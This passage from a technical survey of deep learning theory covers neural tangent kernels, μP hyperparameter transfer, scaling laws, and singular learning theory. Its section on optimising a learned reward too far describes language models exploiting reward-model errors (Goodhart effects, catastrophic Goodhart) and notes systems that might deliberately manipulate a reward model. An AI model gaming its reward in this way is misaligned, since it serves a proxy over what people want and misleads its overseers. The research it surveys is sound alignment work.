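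Jacot and colleagues ran the first checks in the same paper. They chose a target that differed from the network's initial output only by the pattern with eigenvalue 0.00108, so the theory predicted the whole path of training. Among networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the wider ones followed the predicted path more closely, and the narrower ones learned faster than predicted. A separate measurement suggested that the narrower networks learned faster because their kernel grew during training, which has the same effect as a larger learning rate η. Over 200 steps, the kernel grew noticeably in a network of width 500 but hardly at all at width 10,000.

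### Linearized networks

If the weights barely move, a straight-line approximation around their starting values θ₀ should be enough:

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀).

This linearized network is linear in its weights but can still be a complicated function of x. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that its outputs stay within about 1/√n of the real network's throughout training if the learning rate is below a critical value set by the kernel's eigenvalues.

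Lee and colleagues then trained both the network and its linear model and compared them. In a network with five hidden layers of width 2,048, the linear model closely matched individual weights as well as outputs. The hardest test used a wide residual network, a popular design in computer vision, on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The two versions also agreed well there, and the researchers suggested that a "surprising number of realistic neural networks" might operate in this regime.

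However, the test conditions favoured the theory. Lee and colleagues had chosen learning rates small enough for the smooth approximation to hold. The error also grew with the amount of data, although a wider network could compensate. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the two versions could diverge late in training. The experiments confirmed the theorem under roughly the conditions it assumes, but most engineers don't train under those conditions.

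### Exact kernels on CIFAR-10

A fixed kernel can also be used to calculate what an infinitely wide network would predict after training, without training it. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) found an efficient way to compute the exact kernel for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They compared each kernel with a trained network of the same design with 1,024 channels, the convolutional equivalent of width. To keep the comparison fair, they trained the networks without extras such as data augmentation. Some designs used pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image before the last layer.

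| Layers | Network with pooling | Kernel with pooling | Network without pooling | Kernel without pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.8% | 70.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| 4 | 80.9% | 75.9% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| 6 | 83.8% | 76.7% | 64.1% | 66.0% |
| 11 | 82.9% | 77.4% | 69.5% | 65.9% |
| 21 | 83.3% | 77.1% | 75.6% | 64.1% |

The best kernel reached 77.4 per cent accuracy, ten points above the previous record for a kernel fixed in advance, but 5.5 points below the trained network of the same design and more than 6 below the best network. The kernels were more accurate than the trained networks at three layers, but without pooling the trained networks kept improving with depth while the kernels did not.

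In the same paper, Arora and colleagues proved that a trained network of large but finite width makes nearly the same predictions as the kernel, so a mathematical mistake is unlikely to explain the gap. They concluded that finite width must have benefits, and that theories based on the NTK probably could not fully explain why neural networks work so well.

### Lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach had already offered an explanation in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, which first appeared in December 2018. They argued that the linear behaviour comes from the scale of the output and not from width as such. Suppose a network's output starts at zero and we multiply it by 1,000. The weights now have to move only about a thousandth as far to produce the right answers, and over such a short distance the slopes hardly change. Chizat and colleagues called this "lazy training" and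 showed that almost any smooth model can be made to train this way.

For squared error, they derived a condition for it:

‖f₀ − y‖ × ‖∇²f₀‖ / ‖∇f₀‖² must be much smaller than 1.

The first factor is the initial distance from the right answers, and ∇²f₀ measures how quickly the slopes change as the weights move. Multiplying the output by α multiplies ∇²f₀ by α and the denominator by α², so the expression shrinks as 1/α. In a one-hidden-layer network, the factor 1/√n in front of the sum has the same effect as a large α when n is large, but a factor of 1/n does not.

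To test this, Chizat and colleagues trained networks to imitate a small network with three hidden neurons. With the factor 1/√n, the error on new data rose as they added neurons, but with 1/n it stayed close to zero. In 2019 they added experiments on CIFAR-10, where a widened version of the standard network VGG-11 scored 89.7 per cent with ordinary training and 61.7 per cent with lazy training. A residual network scored 91.0 and 56.7 per cent.

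These figures exaggerate how much accuracy is lost through lazy training. The lazy networks reached only 61.0 and 55.0 per cent on their training images, so they had not finished learning even those. Some eigenvalues were so small that the corresponding errors would have taken far too long to disappear. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the result of complete training directly, so their gap of 5 or 6 points is a better estimate.

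### Comparing finite and infinite networks systematically

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) investigated which training practices make finite networks behave differently from their kernels. They tested each practice on three architectures (fully connected, convolutional with pooling, and convolutional without pooling). Computing the kernel for the pooled architecture on CIFAR-10 typically took about 1,200 GPU hours.

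The kernels beat fully connected networks even after the team added several common improvements to the networks. The networks matched the kernels only when the team averaged the outputs of many networks, which suggests that they had done worse mainly because of random variation between training runs. For convolutional networks with pooling, the trained networks beat the kernels, and averaging put them well ahead of the best kernel.

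Large learning rates and weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, made even wide networks behave differently from the kernel. Both are common in practice and usually improved accuracy. Lee and colleagues also found that the NTK usually did worse than a simpler kernel that describes training only the last layer. This suggests that the NTK doesn't capture the main benefit of training the earlier layers.

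Still, the accuracy gap was weaker evidence than it first appeared, because preprocessing the images in a certain way brought the accuracy of the kernel for pooled networks to within 1 or 2 points of the basic trained network's. Researchers needed a test on which the theory would fail more clearly.

### A limit in which features change

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, showed that the NTK limit can't account for transfer learning. Engineers often train a network on a large general task, then keep its hidden layers and train a new last layer for another task. This works because the first round of training has changed the network's features, the values that its hidden neurons compute from an input. As the network's width n grows toward the NTK limit, training changes each neuron's value by only about 1/√n, so in the limit the features are the same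 as in a random network. Yang and Hu proved that training on the general task would then be useless for the new one, even if the engineer retrained every layer. Large language models depend on this kind of prior training, so the NTK limit can't describe how they learn.

The remedy was to replace 1/√n in the one-layer network with 1/n and make the learning rate n times larger to compensate. The slope for each weight uᵢ is now about 1/n, and multiplying it by the larger learning rate gives a change of about 1, so the features change by about the same amount at any width. The output does too, although at infinite width it starts at exactly zero.

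Other researchers had already studied this limit for one hidden layer. Yang and Hu extended it to deep networks and considered a family of rules for scaling the initial weights and learning rates with width. They proved that, under any stable rule that lets the network learn, either the features change in the limit or training follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The theorem assumes that the number of training steps does not grow with width. Their preferred rule, the maximal update parametrization or μP, makes every layer change as much as possible without the outputs diverging.

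Yang and Hu tested the theory on tasks that depend on learned features. One was Word2Vec, which represents words as lists of numbers that can be tested with analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". The infinite network with changing features beat both the NTK and finite networks, and the finite networks came closer to it as they got wider. The infinite network also separated the names of American cities from those of states, while the NTK's arrangement was essentially random. In another experiment, Yang and Hu confirmed the prediction that the largest stable learning rate would fall in inverse proportion to width under the standard rule but stay constant under μP.

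### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Before training, developers must choose hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate. They usually train a model many times with different settings and keep the best ones, but this is too expensive for a model with billions of weights. Copying the settings of a smaller model often fails. In *Tensor Programs V*, for example, the best learning rate for an image classifier with two hidden layers shifted roughly tenfold as the width rose from 256 to 8,192.

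*Tensor Programs V* (2022) explains the solution by comparing it with adding random numbers. Suppose we add n random numbers, each +1 or −1, and want to multiply the total by a constant c so that the result has a typical size of about 1. The best c is 0.1 for 100 numbers and 0.01 for 10,000, so using 0.1 for 10,000 numbers gives a result ten times too big. But if we write c = α/√n, the best α is 1 in both cases.

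μP does the same for a network's settings. In the image classifier, it multiplies the learning rate of the first layer by n, divides that of the last layer by n, and reduces the initial variance of the last layer's weights from 1/n to 1/n². With these changes, the best learning rate at width 128 was also the best at width 8,192. The procedure, called μTransfer, has three steps: set up the large model in μP, tune a small version of it, and copy the settings across.

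Settings found on a model with 13 million weights gave BERT-large, a language model with 350 million, better results than its published ones. All the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. Settings found on a model with 40 million weights gave better results than those published for the 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, and the tuning took only 7 per cent of the compute used to train the large model. The theory covers transfer between widths, but the evidence for transfer across depth, batch size and training time was only experimental. The settings for weight decay did not transfer.

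### Proofs and complications since 2025

The argument for transfer was still partly heuristic. A network with a well-behaved limit should plausibly have a best learning rate that settles down as width grows, but nobody had proved this until *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) did so for deep linear networks. After any given number of steps, the best learning rate approaches a nonzero constant under μP as width grows, whereas under the standard rule it shrinks towards zero. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Hayou with the first formal proof. Engineers had already been using the method for years by then, and the proof does not cover the nonlinear networks used in practice.

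Experiments suggested that μP was not the only reason the method worked. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) examines language models of up to a billion weights. The usual form of weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ now stands for the strength of the decay. With Adam, the standard training algorithm for language models, μP lowers the learning rate η of the hidden layers in proportion to width, so a model eight times wider has decay eight times weaker in those layers. In long training runs, learning rates transferred poorly with this form but well with independent weight decay, which multiplies the weights by 1 − λ. The paper concludes that independent weight decay is a central cause of transfer in practice.

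*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that μTransfer works mainly early in training and that longer runs need adjustments to weight decay. Yang and Hu's theorem applies when the number of steps stays fixed as the width grows, so one might expect trouble in real training runs, which are long.

### Average cases and worst cases

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues cited this history in arguing that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. They conclude that the NTK limit is "not the right one to study" for understanding how features form, but they keep linearized networks as a solvable toy model. Such networks allow accurate predictions of error on new data and reproduce some scaling laws, and recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning a language model is close to linear. The Alignment Research Center also uses wide networks as a test bed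 for estimating behaviour from random weights.

Simon and colleagues want a theory that predicts average behaviour accurately, even if that means giving up rigorous bounds on the worst case. Classical learning theory supplied such bounds for simple models, but neural networks perform much better than the bounds guarantee. Simon and colleagues compare the theory they want to mechanics in physics, and ask that "every major development should be unambiguously verified in experiment". They also want theorists to state where a result stops applying, and they expect their own theory to fail in many small or specially constructed cases. Those failures may be acceptable in engineering, but they are more serious for safety, where a single rare input can matter more than the average, like the input of all +1s in the earlier example.

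Simon and colleagues answer the objections that a fundamental theory is impossible and that it would not matter much. They accept that training is too complex to follow weight by weight. A gas also has too many molecules to follow, but a short equation relates its pressure, volume and temperature, and they think limits such as infinite width can play the same role for networks. They concede that theory has little part in everyday practice and that engineers found most of their methods by trial and error, but they cite the transfer of hyperparameters as one place where this has begun to change. They also acknowledge that each solvable model of a network with changing features captures only part of how such networks learn, and that no unified framework yet connects these models.

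## Scaling laws for training and for over-optimised rewards

Theorists had a theorem about the neural tangent kernel before they looked for networks that fit it, whereas work on scaling laws began with measurements. Engineers noticed that a network's loss falls in a regular way as they enlarge the network or give it more data, and theorists have been trying to explain the pattern ever since. Alignment researchers later found a similar pattern when developers train an AI system hard against an imperfect measure of what people want.

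### Power laws in size, data and compute

A scaling law relates a model's loss to its number of weights N, the amount of training data D or the compute C, which is the total number of arithmetic operations in training. For language models, D is a number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model reads. The usual form is a power law plus a constant:

L = E + A/N^α.

E is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model. It is above zero for text because nobody can predict every next word. If α is 0.35, multiplying the number of weights by ten divides the rest of the loss by 10^0.35, or about 2.2, whether the model grows from a million weights to ten million or from a billion to ten billion.

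Simon and colleagues trace scaling laws to work by Hestness and colleagues in 2017, and compare them with the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which scientists measured long before anyone could derive them. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss follows power laws in model size, data and compute, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's depth and width made little difference within a wide range.

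Kaplan and colleagues also used their laws to advise developers on how to split a fixed compute budget between model size and data. Training a language model takes about 6ND operations, so a larger model must train on less data. They concluded that the best size grows as C^0.73, which favours very large models trained on relatively little data. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

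### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer after training more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights. They estimated the best size in three ways. First, they trained models of each size for several lengths of time and picked out the lowest loss for every amount of compute. Then they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the model within each, which gave a valley-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom. Finally, they fitted one formula to all the results:

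L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. The recommended model sizes diverge quickly as compute grows. With 100 times the compute, an exponent of 0.73 means using 100^0.73 ≈ 29 times the weights and only about 3.5 times the data, while an exponent of 0.5 means using 10 times as much of each.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their result by extrapolating to a model far larger than those used in their fits. They predicted that Gopher's compute would have been better used to train a model a quarter of its size on four times the data. The largest training run in their second method had used less than a hundredth of that compute. They trained the predicted model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge,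 more than 7 points above Gopher.

This was strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its data, but weaker evidence for any particular exponent. The third method estimated the best size for that budget at 40 billion weights, and the better performance of a 70-billion-weight model could not show which of the three estimates was closest.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the error in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling laws to the learning rate schedule. Engineers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a training run, and the final loss is lowest if the rate reaches its minimum just as the run ends. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model and read off losses partway through. Because the rate had not finished falling, those losses were too high and made short training runs look worse than they were.

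Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They copied the main features of Kaplan's set-up, changed them in stages and measured the exponent after each stage. The experiments took more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text.

| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
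| Close copy of Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the last layer's computation | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune settings for each size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The copy gave an exponent near 0.88, which was Kaplan's raw figure before a correction for batch size reduced it to 0.73. The largest change came from counting the computation in the network's last layer. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10 per cent for the larger models in the study but by about 90 per cent for the smallest, which changes the slope of the fitted line. The warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually, was also too long, so small models had to train for longer than was efficient to get through it.

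Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, made little difference. In the last stage, Porian and colleagues dropped decay altogether, tuned the learning rate, batch size and one other setting for each model size, and still got an exponent of about 0.5. μTransfer is meant to avoid such retuning. So Hoffmann and colleagues were right about the exponent but mostly wrong about why Kaplan's differed.

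Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, independently attributed much of the gap to a related choice by Kaplan and colleagues not to count the weights that turn tokens into lists of numbers. Leaving out these weights matters most in small models. When Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's study under those conditions, they got exponents close to Kaplan's.

Hoffmann's own third estimate also contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a graph in the paper by reading the position and colour of each dot, then fitted the formula again. For a fixed C = 6ND, the formula gives a best size that grows as

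C^(β/(α+β)).

The published fit had α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which gives about 0.46. The new fit had α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, which gives 0.51. At Chinchilla's scale, the published fit recommended about 70 tokens per weight and the new fit about 20. Chinchilla was trained on 20.

The narrow range that Hoffmann and colleagues gave for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was another sign of an error. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have taken some 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that their program had stopped before it reached the best fit because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. They had noticed in 2022 that the third method favoured smaller models, but had attributed this to a slight curve in the data. The error did little harm to their main conclusion because they had two other estimates that didn't depend on the program.

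A later test of the analysis, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), also supports that conclusion. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to replicate them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio of 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model, so many developers train smaller models, which are cheaper to run, on far more data.

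### The dimension of the data

None of these measurements explains why the loss follows a power law. One theory starts from the geometry of the data. A photograph may contain a million pixels, but if we photograph one face and change only the angle of the head and the position of a lamp, a few numbers determine every pixel. The photographs therefore lie near a surface with few dimensions, called a manifold. Its number of dimensions, d, is the intrinsic dimension of the data.

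Suppose D training points are spread over this surface. The distance between neighbours is proportional to D^(−1/d), because filling a d-dimensional space twice as finely takes 2^d times as many points. Suppose also that the network does no more than draw straight lines between the points it has seen. For a smooth target, the error of a straight line grows as the square of the distance it spans. With squared error as the loss, we square this again and get

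L ∝ (D^(−1/d))⁴ = D^(−4/d).

The same argument applies to the number of weights if adding weights lets the network handle smaller regions separately. Doubling the data halves the loss in four dimensions, but in forty dimensions the exponent is 0.1, so halving the loss takes 2^10, or about a thousand, times as much data.

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposed the exponent 4/d, where d is the dimension of that manifold. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri and colleagues, 2021) made this part of a wider theory, which distinguishes a "resolution-limited" regime, where the exponent depends on the data, from a "variance-limited" one, where it does not. If we fix the amount of data and widen the network, it approaches an infinite-width limit. If the approach is smooth, the leading difference from that limit is proportional to 1/width,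 so the exponent is 1 whatever the data are. Exponents for large language models are far below 1, so any explanation of them has to come from the resolution-limited regime.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the prediction by training one network to imitate another, the "teacher". The teacher had random weights, and they could choose how many input dimensions it depended on. They measured the intrinsic dimension and the exponent separately, and the measurements agreed with the formula. They also ran tests on image classifiers and GPT-type language models.

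The theory is harder to test on real data because its prediction is looser there. The 4 in 4/d is only a minimum, as *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) notes in applying the theory to models of molecules. If the first terms of the error cancel, the exponent is n/d for some larger n, so a measured exponent above 4/d doesn't contradict the theory. The chemistry paper infers a low dimension from a measured exponent of 0.54. With n = 4 the dimension is about 7, but this tests the theory only if someone also measures the dimension another way. Text is a sequence of separate symbols, so it isn't obvious what the smooth surface would be.

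### Skills learned in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead suppose that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. One piece might be a rule of grammar and another a fact about a city. In their model, the network learns the most frequently useful pieces first.

Number the skills from most to least common, and suppose that the share of predictions that need skill k is proportional to k^(−s), with s greater than 1. A network that has learned the first n skills still makes mistakes whenever it needs one of the others. Adding up those cases gives

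L − E ∝ Σ k^(−s) over all k > n, which is about n^(−(s−1))/(s−1).

If every skill takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to N and the exponent for size is s − 1. The network needs to encounter each skill a certain number of times to learn it, so learning skill k takes time proportional to k^s. After time T it has learned about T^(1/s) skills, so the exponent for training time is (s − 1)/s. This theory also explains how a model can suddenly acquire an ability while its total loss falls smoothly, because the total averages over very many small jumps.

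Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets, where they knew the skills in advance. For language models, they first had to find the skills, so they used the gradients of the loss to sort a model's predictions into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill. They found, tentatively, that the frequencies of these groups roughly followed the required power law. This evidence depends on how well the groups match the model's actual skills.

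The theory does worse when it has to account for two exponents at once. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for size accurately but usually gives too low an exponent for training time. The fits described above show the same problem in the exponent for data, which is comparable because a model that sees each token once has a training time proportional to its data. Besiroglu's corrected exponent for size is 0.35, so s is 1.35 and the theory predicts an exponent for data of 0.35/1.35, or 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37. Hoffmann's faulty fit gave 0.28, which would have made the theory look much more accurate. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that theorists, including Michaud, had used Hoffmann's fitted numbers.

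Another problem is that the exponent for size is zero at s = 1, the value in Zipf's law for word frequencies. Larger models would then gain almost nothing. *Physics of Skill Learning* proposes other models of how skills depend on one another, one of which gives equal exponents for size and time.

### Exponents from the statistics of text

Both theories have a quantity, d or s, that is difficult to measure except through the scaling law it is supposed to explain. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty by using two properties of the text itself.

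The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance n between them grows. They found that it falls roughly as n^(−δ). The second is how much a longer context helps predict the next token. The remaining uncertainty falls toward its final value as n^(−γ), where n is now the length of the context.

The derivation then takes three steps. In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√D, so a model can detect a real one only if n^(−δ) is larger than D^(−1/2). This limits the useful context to about D^(1/(2δ)) tokens. If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that range, its excess loss is the uncertainty that remains at the edge of it:

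L − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2δ)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, they measured γ = 0.325 and δ = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, made from Wikipedia articles, they measured 0.265 and 0.94, which gives 0.141. They trained GPT-2- and LLaMA-style models from scratch on different amounts of this text, and the losses fell at close to the predicted rates. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length changes with the amount of data. After rescaling with γ and δ, the curves for many lengths fell on nearly the same line, which is less likely to happen by chance than a single matching slope.

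This argument is heuristic, and its least certain step is the assumption of quick learning. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this assumption separately for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the loss at each length approached its final value faster than the total loss fell. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for kernel methods, including those in the last section.

The two inputs are not entirely independent of neural networks, because γ had to be estimated from the losses of trained models. Several different kinds of model gave similar values, which makes it more likely that γ is a property of the text rather than of the models. The larger limitation is that the experiments tested useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, while commercial models are trained on trillions of tokens and use contexts of more than 100,000.

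In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers, the standard design for language models, to predict random walks on graphs. They found scaling laws even when the correlations in the data had no power-law structure. The derivation from text may still be right for text, but it can't explain scaling laws in general.

Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) studied model size instead of the amount of data in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*. Their toy model predicts each token from the one before it and represents tokens by fixed random lists of numbers. They derived how the model's error depends on the length of these lists when token frequencies follow a power law, and the predicted curves closely matched experiments on WikiText2 and OpenWebText. Simon and colleagues consider the question open because no theory yet predicts the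 exponents reliably across realistic settings.

### Optimising a learned reward too far

Developers use a second kind of training to make language models helpful. They show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train another network, the reward model, to predict the choices. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. But the score is a proxy for what people want, and the language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

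Measuring the effect would normally take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model, with 6 billion weights, in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward and used them to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights on most of these pairs, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

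They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence K between the new model and the original. K is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under the new model than under the original. One simple way to optimise is to sample n responses and keep the one with the highest score, which gives K = log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for n = 1,000.

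The gold reward first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling it followed

R = a√K − bK,

and for reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights,

R = √K (a − b log √K).

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the proxy. In the first formula, the gold reward peaks at √K = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at √K = a/b, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. In the second, the gold reward returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so their gold reward fell more slowly.

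Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n sampling after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where K is about 10, and it held. This was a genuine prediction, although they had found the formula by trying different ones rather than deriving it from theory. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model.

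They also compared their results with a simple theory in which the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise each follow a bell curve. Selecting responses with high proxy scores then favours both high quality and lucky noise. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, the gold reward rises by half as much as the proxy score. Under this theory, the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. It did fall in the experiments, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

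The experiment uses a gold model in place of a person, so it can't reveal cases where people's judgements differ from what they really want. Gao and colleagues also warn that the formulas may break down for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers usually guard against over-optimisation by subtracting a multiple of K from the reward, so that the language model gains from moving far from the original only if its score rises by more than this penalty. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the gold reward no more than stopping the training early did, though they suspected that this result depended on their settings.

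Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked when the penalty is guaranteed to work. They wrote the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. Their answer depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as t grows, the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential, such as e^(−t) or e^(−t/100).

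They proved that if the scores of the original model's responses are heavy-tailed, some other model achieves an average score as high as you like with a divergence as close to zero as you like. To construct it, take all the responses that score above some large t and raise their total probability to c/t. The average score goes up by at least about c, since an event with probability c/t now contributes at least t. The divergence is roughly

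(c/t) × log[(c/t)/P(U > t)].

If P(U > t) is t^(−3), c = 1 and t = 1,000, responses with U > 1,000 go from occurring once in a billion times to once in a thousand. The divergence is only about 0.013, and it goes to zero as t grows. With a light tail of e^(−t), the same change requires a divergence of about 1, and increasing t doesn't reduce it.

If the large scores come from errors while the true value is light-tailed, such a model has an enormous score but is hardly better than the original. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The theorem holds whether or not the errors are independent of the true value. But it shows only that such models exist, not that training would find one, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a penalty would more likely produce a different model.

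They also proved that if the error X and the true value V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit. The best model under the penalty multiplies the probability of each response by e^(λU), where λ grows as the penalty weakens. Since U = V + X, this factor is the product of e^(λV) and e^(λX), so errors independent of V cannot stop the model from favouring more valuable responses.

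Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores looked close to a bell curve, while Starling's results were ambiguous. In a more realistic test, using 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores also looked light-tailed.

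Random samples give little information about very rare events, so they also used a search algorithm to construct text with a high score. The best result scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but the chat model was astronomically unlikely to write it. Writing it 1 per cent of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 at a divergence of more than 13. For these two models, they found no sign of the exploits described in the theorem, which gain a high reward at a small divergence. They could not rule them out, since there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and a light-tailed score suggests but does not prove a light-tailed error. Results from two models are also limited evidence about future rewards. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an AI that trades stocks might well have a heavy-tailed reward.

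Their two findings seem to conflict with Gao's. If errors are light-tailed and independent, the true reward should keep rising, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because the features that wrongly raise a reward model's score may also make a response worse. They say the reward models in Gao's study might instead have had heavy tails.

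One example shows why it matters whether the error is independent of the true value. Suppose the true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with a true value between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have no error. The errors average zero at every true value and have light tails. But the very highest scores come almost entirely from the responses with errors, none of which has a true value above 1, so past some point a higher score no longer indicates a better response.

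### How much reward a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for how over-optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a toy model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They proved that with M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

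σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The K in the bound is the divergence from the original model, and it accounts for the √K rise that Gao and colleagues measured. The logarithm comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of m draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average. Aouad and colleagues also proved that a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of the bound. They advise letting K grow in proportion to log M, since a smaller divergence wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

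To check the dependence on data, they repeated Gao's experiment with a gold model of 70 billion weights, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The highest gold reward grew in line with √(log M), which accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation when the labels had no noise. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only about 40 per cent. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M) (99.0 per cent against 99.2), so only the results for the two larger proxies clearly support the square root.

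The theorem explains why the reward rises and levels off, but not why it falls. It gives an upper limit on the reward from the best possible use of the data, and a language model that exploits a flawed proxy can score anywhere below that limit. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences, or with a language model whose weights change during the optimisation.

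## Singular learning theory and the stages of training

Scaling laws describe how fast the loss falls, but not what a network has learned at a given point. Small networks often learn in stages, in which the loss stays level for a while, drops, and levels off again. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed from about 2000, offers a possible explanation. Its theorems are about Bayesian learning, an idealised procedure that developers don't use to train large networks, so researchers have had to test whether the results apply to ordinary training.

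### Fit, complexity and the learning coefficient

Bayesian learning doesn't look for one best set of weights. It starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights, called the prior, and multiplies the probability of each setting w by

e^(−nLₙ(w)),

where n is the number of data points and Lₙ(w) is the average loss on them. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the posterior.

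The share of the posterior near a solution depends on how well the solution fits and on how many nearby settings fit almost as well. Watanabe proved that for large n, and apart from smaller terms, the negative logarithm of this share (before rescaling) is

F = nLₙ(w*) + λ log n,

where w* is the best setting in the neighbourhood. The neighbourhood with the lowest F has the most probability. The first term measures fit and the second measures complexity.

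In simple statistical models, λ, which Watanabe called the learning coefficient, is half the number of parameters. The formula is then the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have long used to penalise models with many parameters. It assumes that any change to the best parameters makes the fit worse. Neural networks violate this assumption because some weights can change together without affecting the output, so their λ can be much smaller than half the parameter count.

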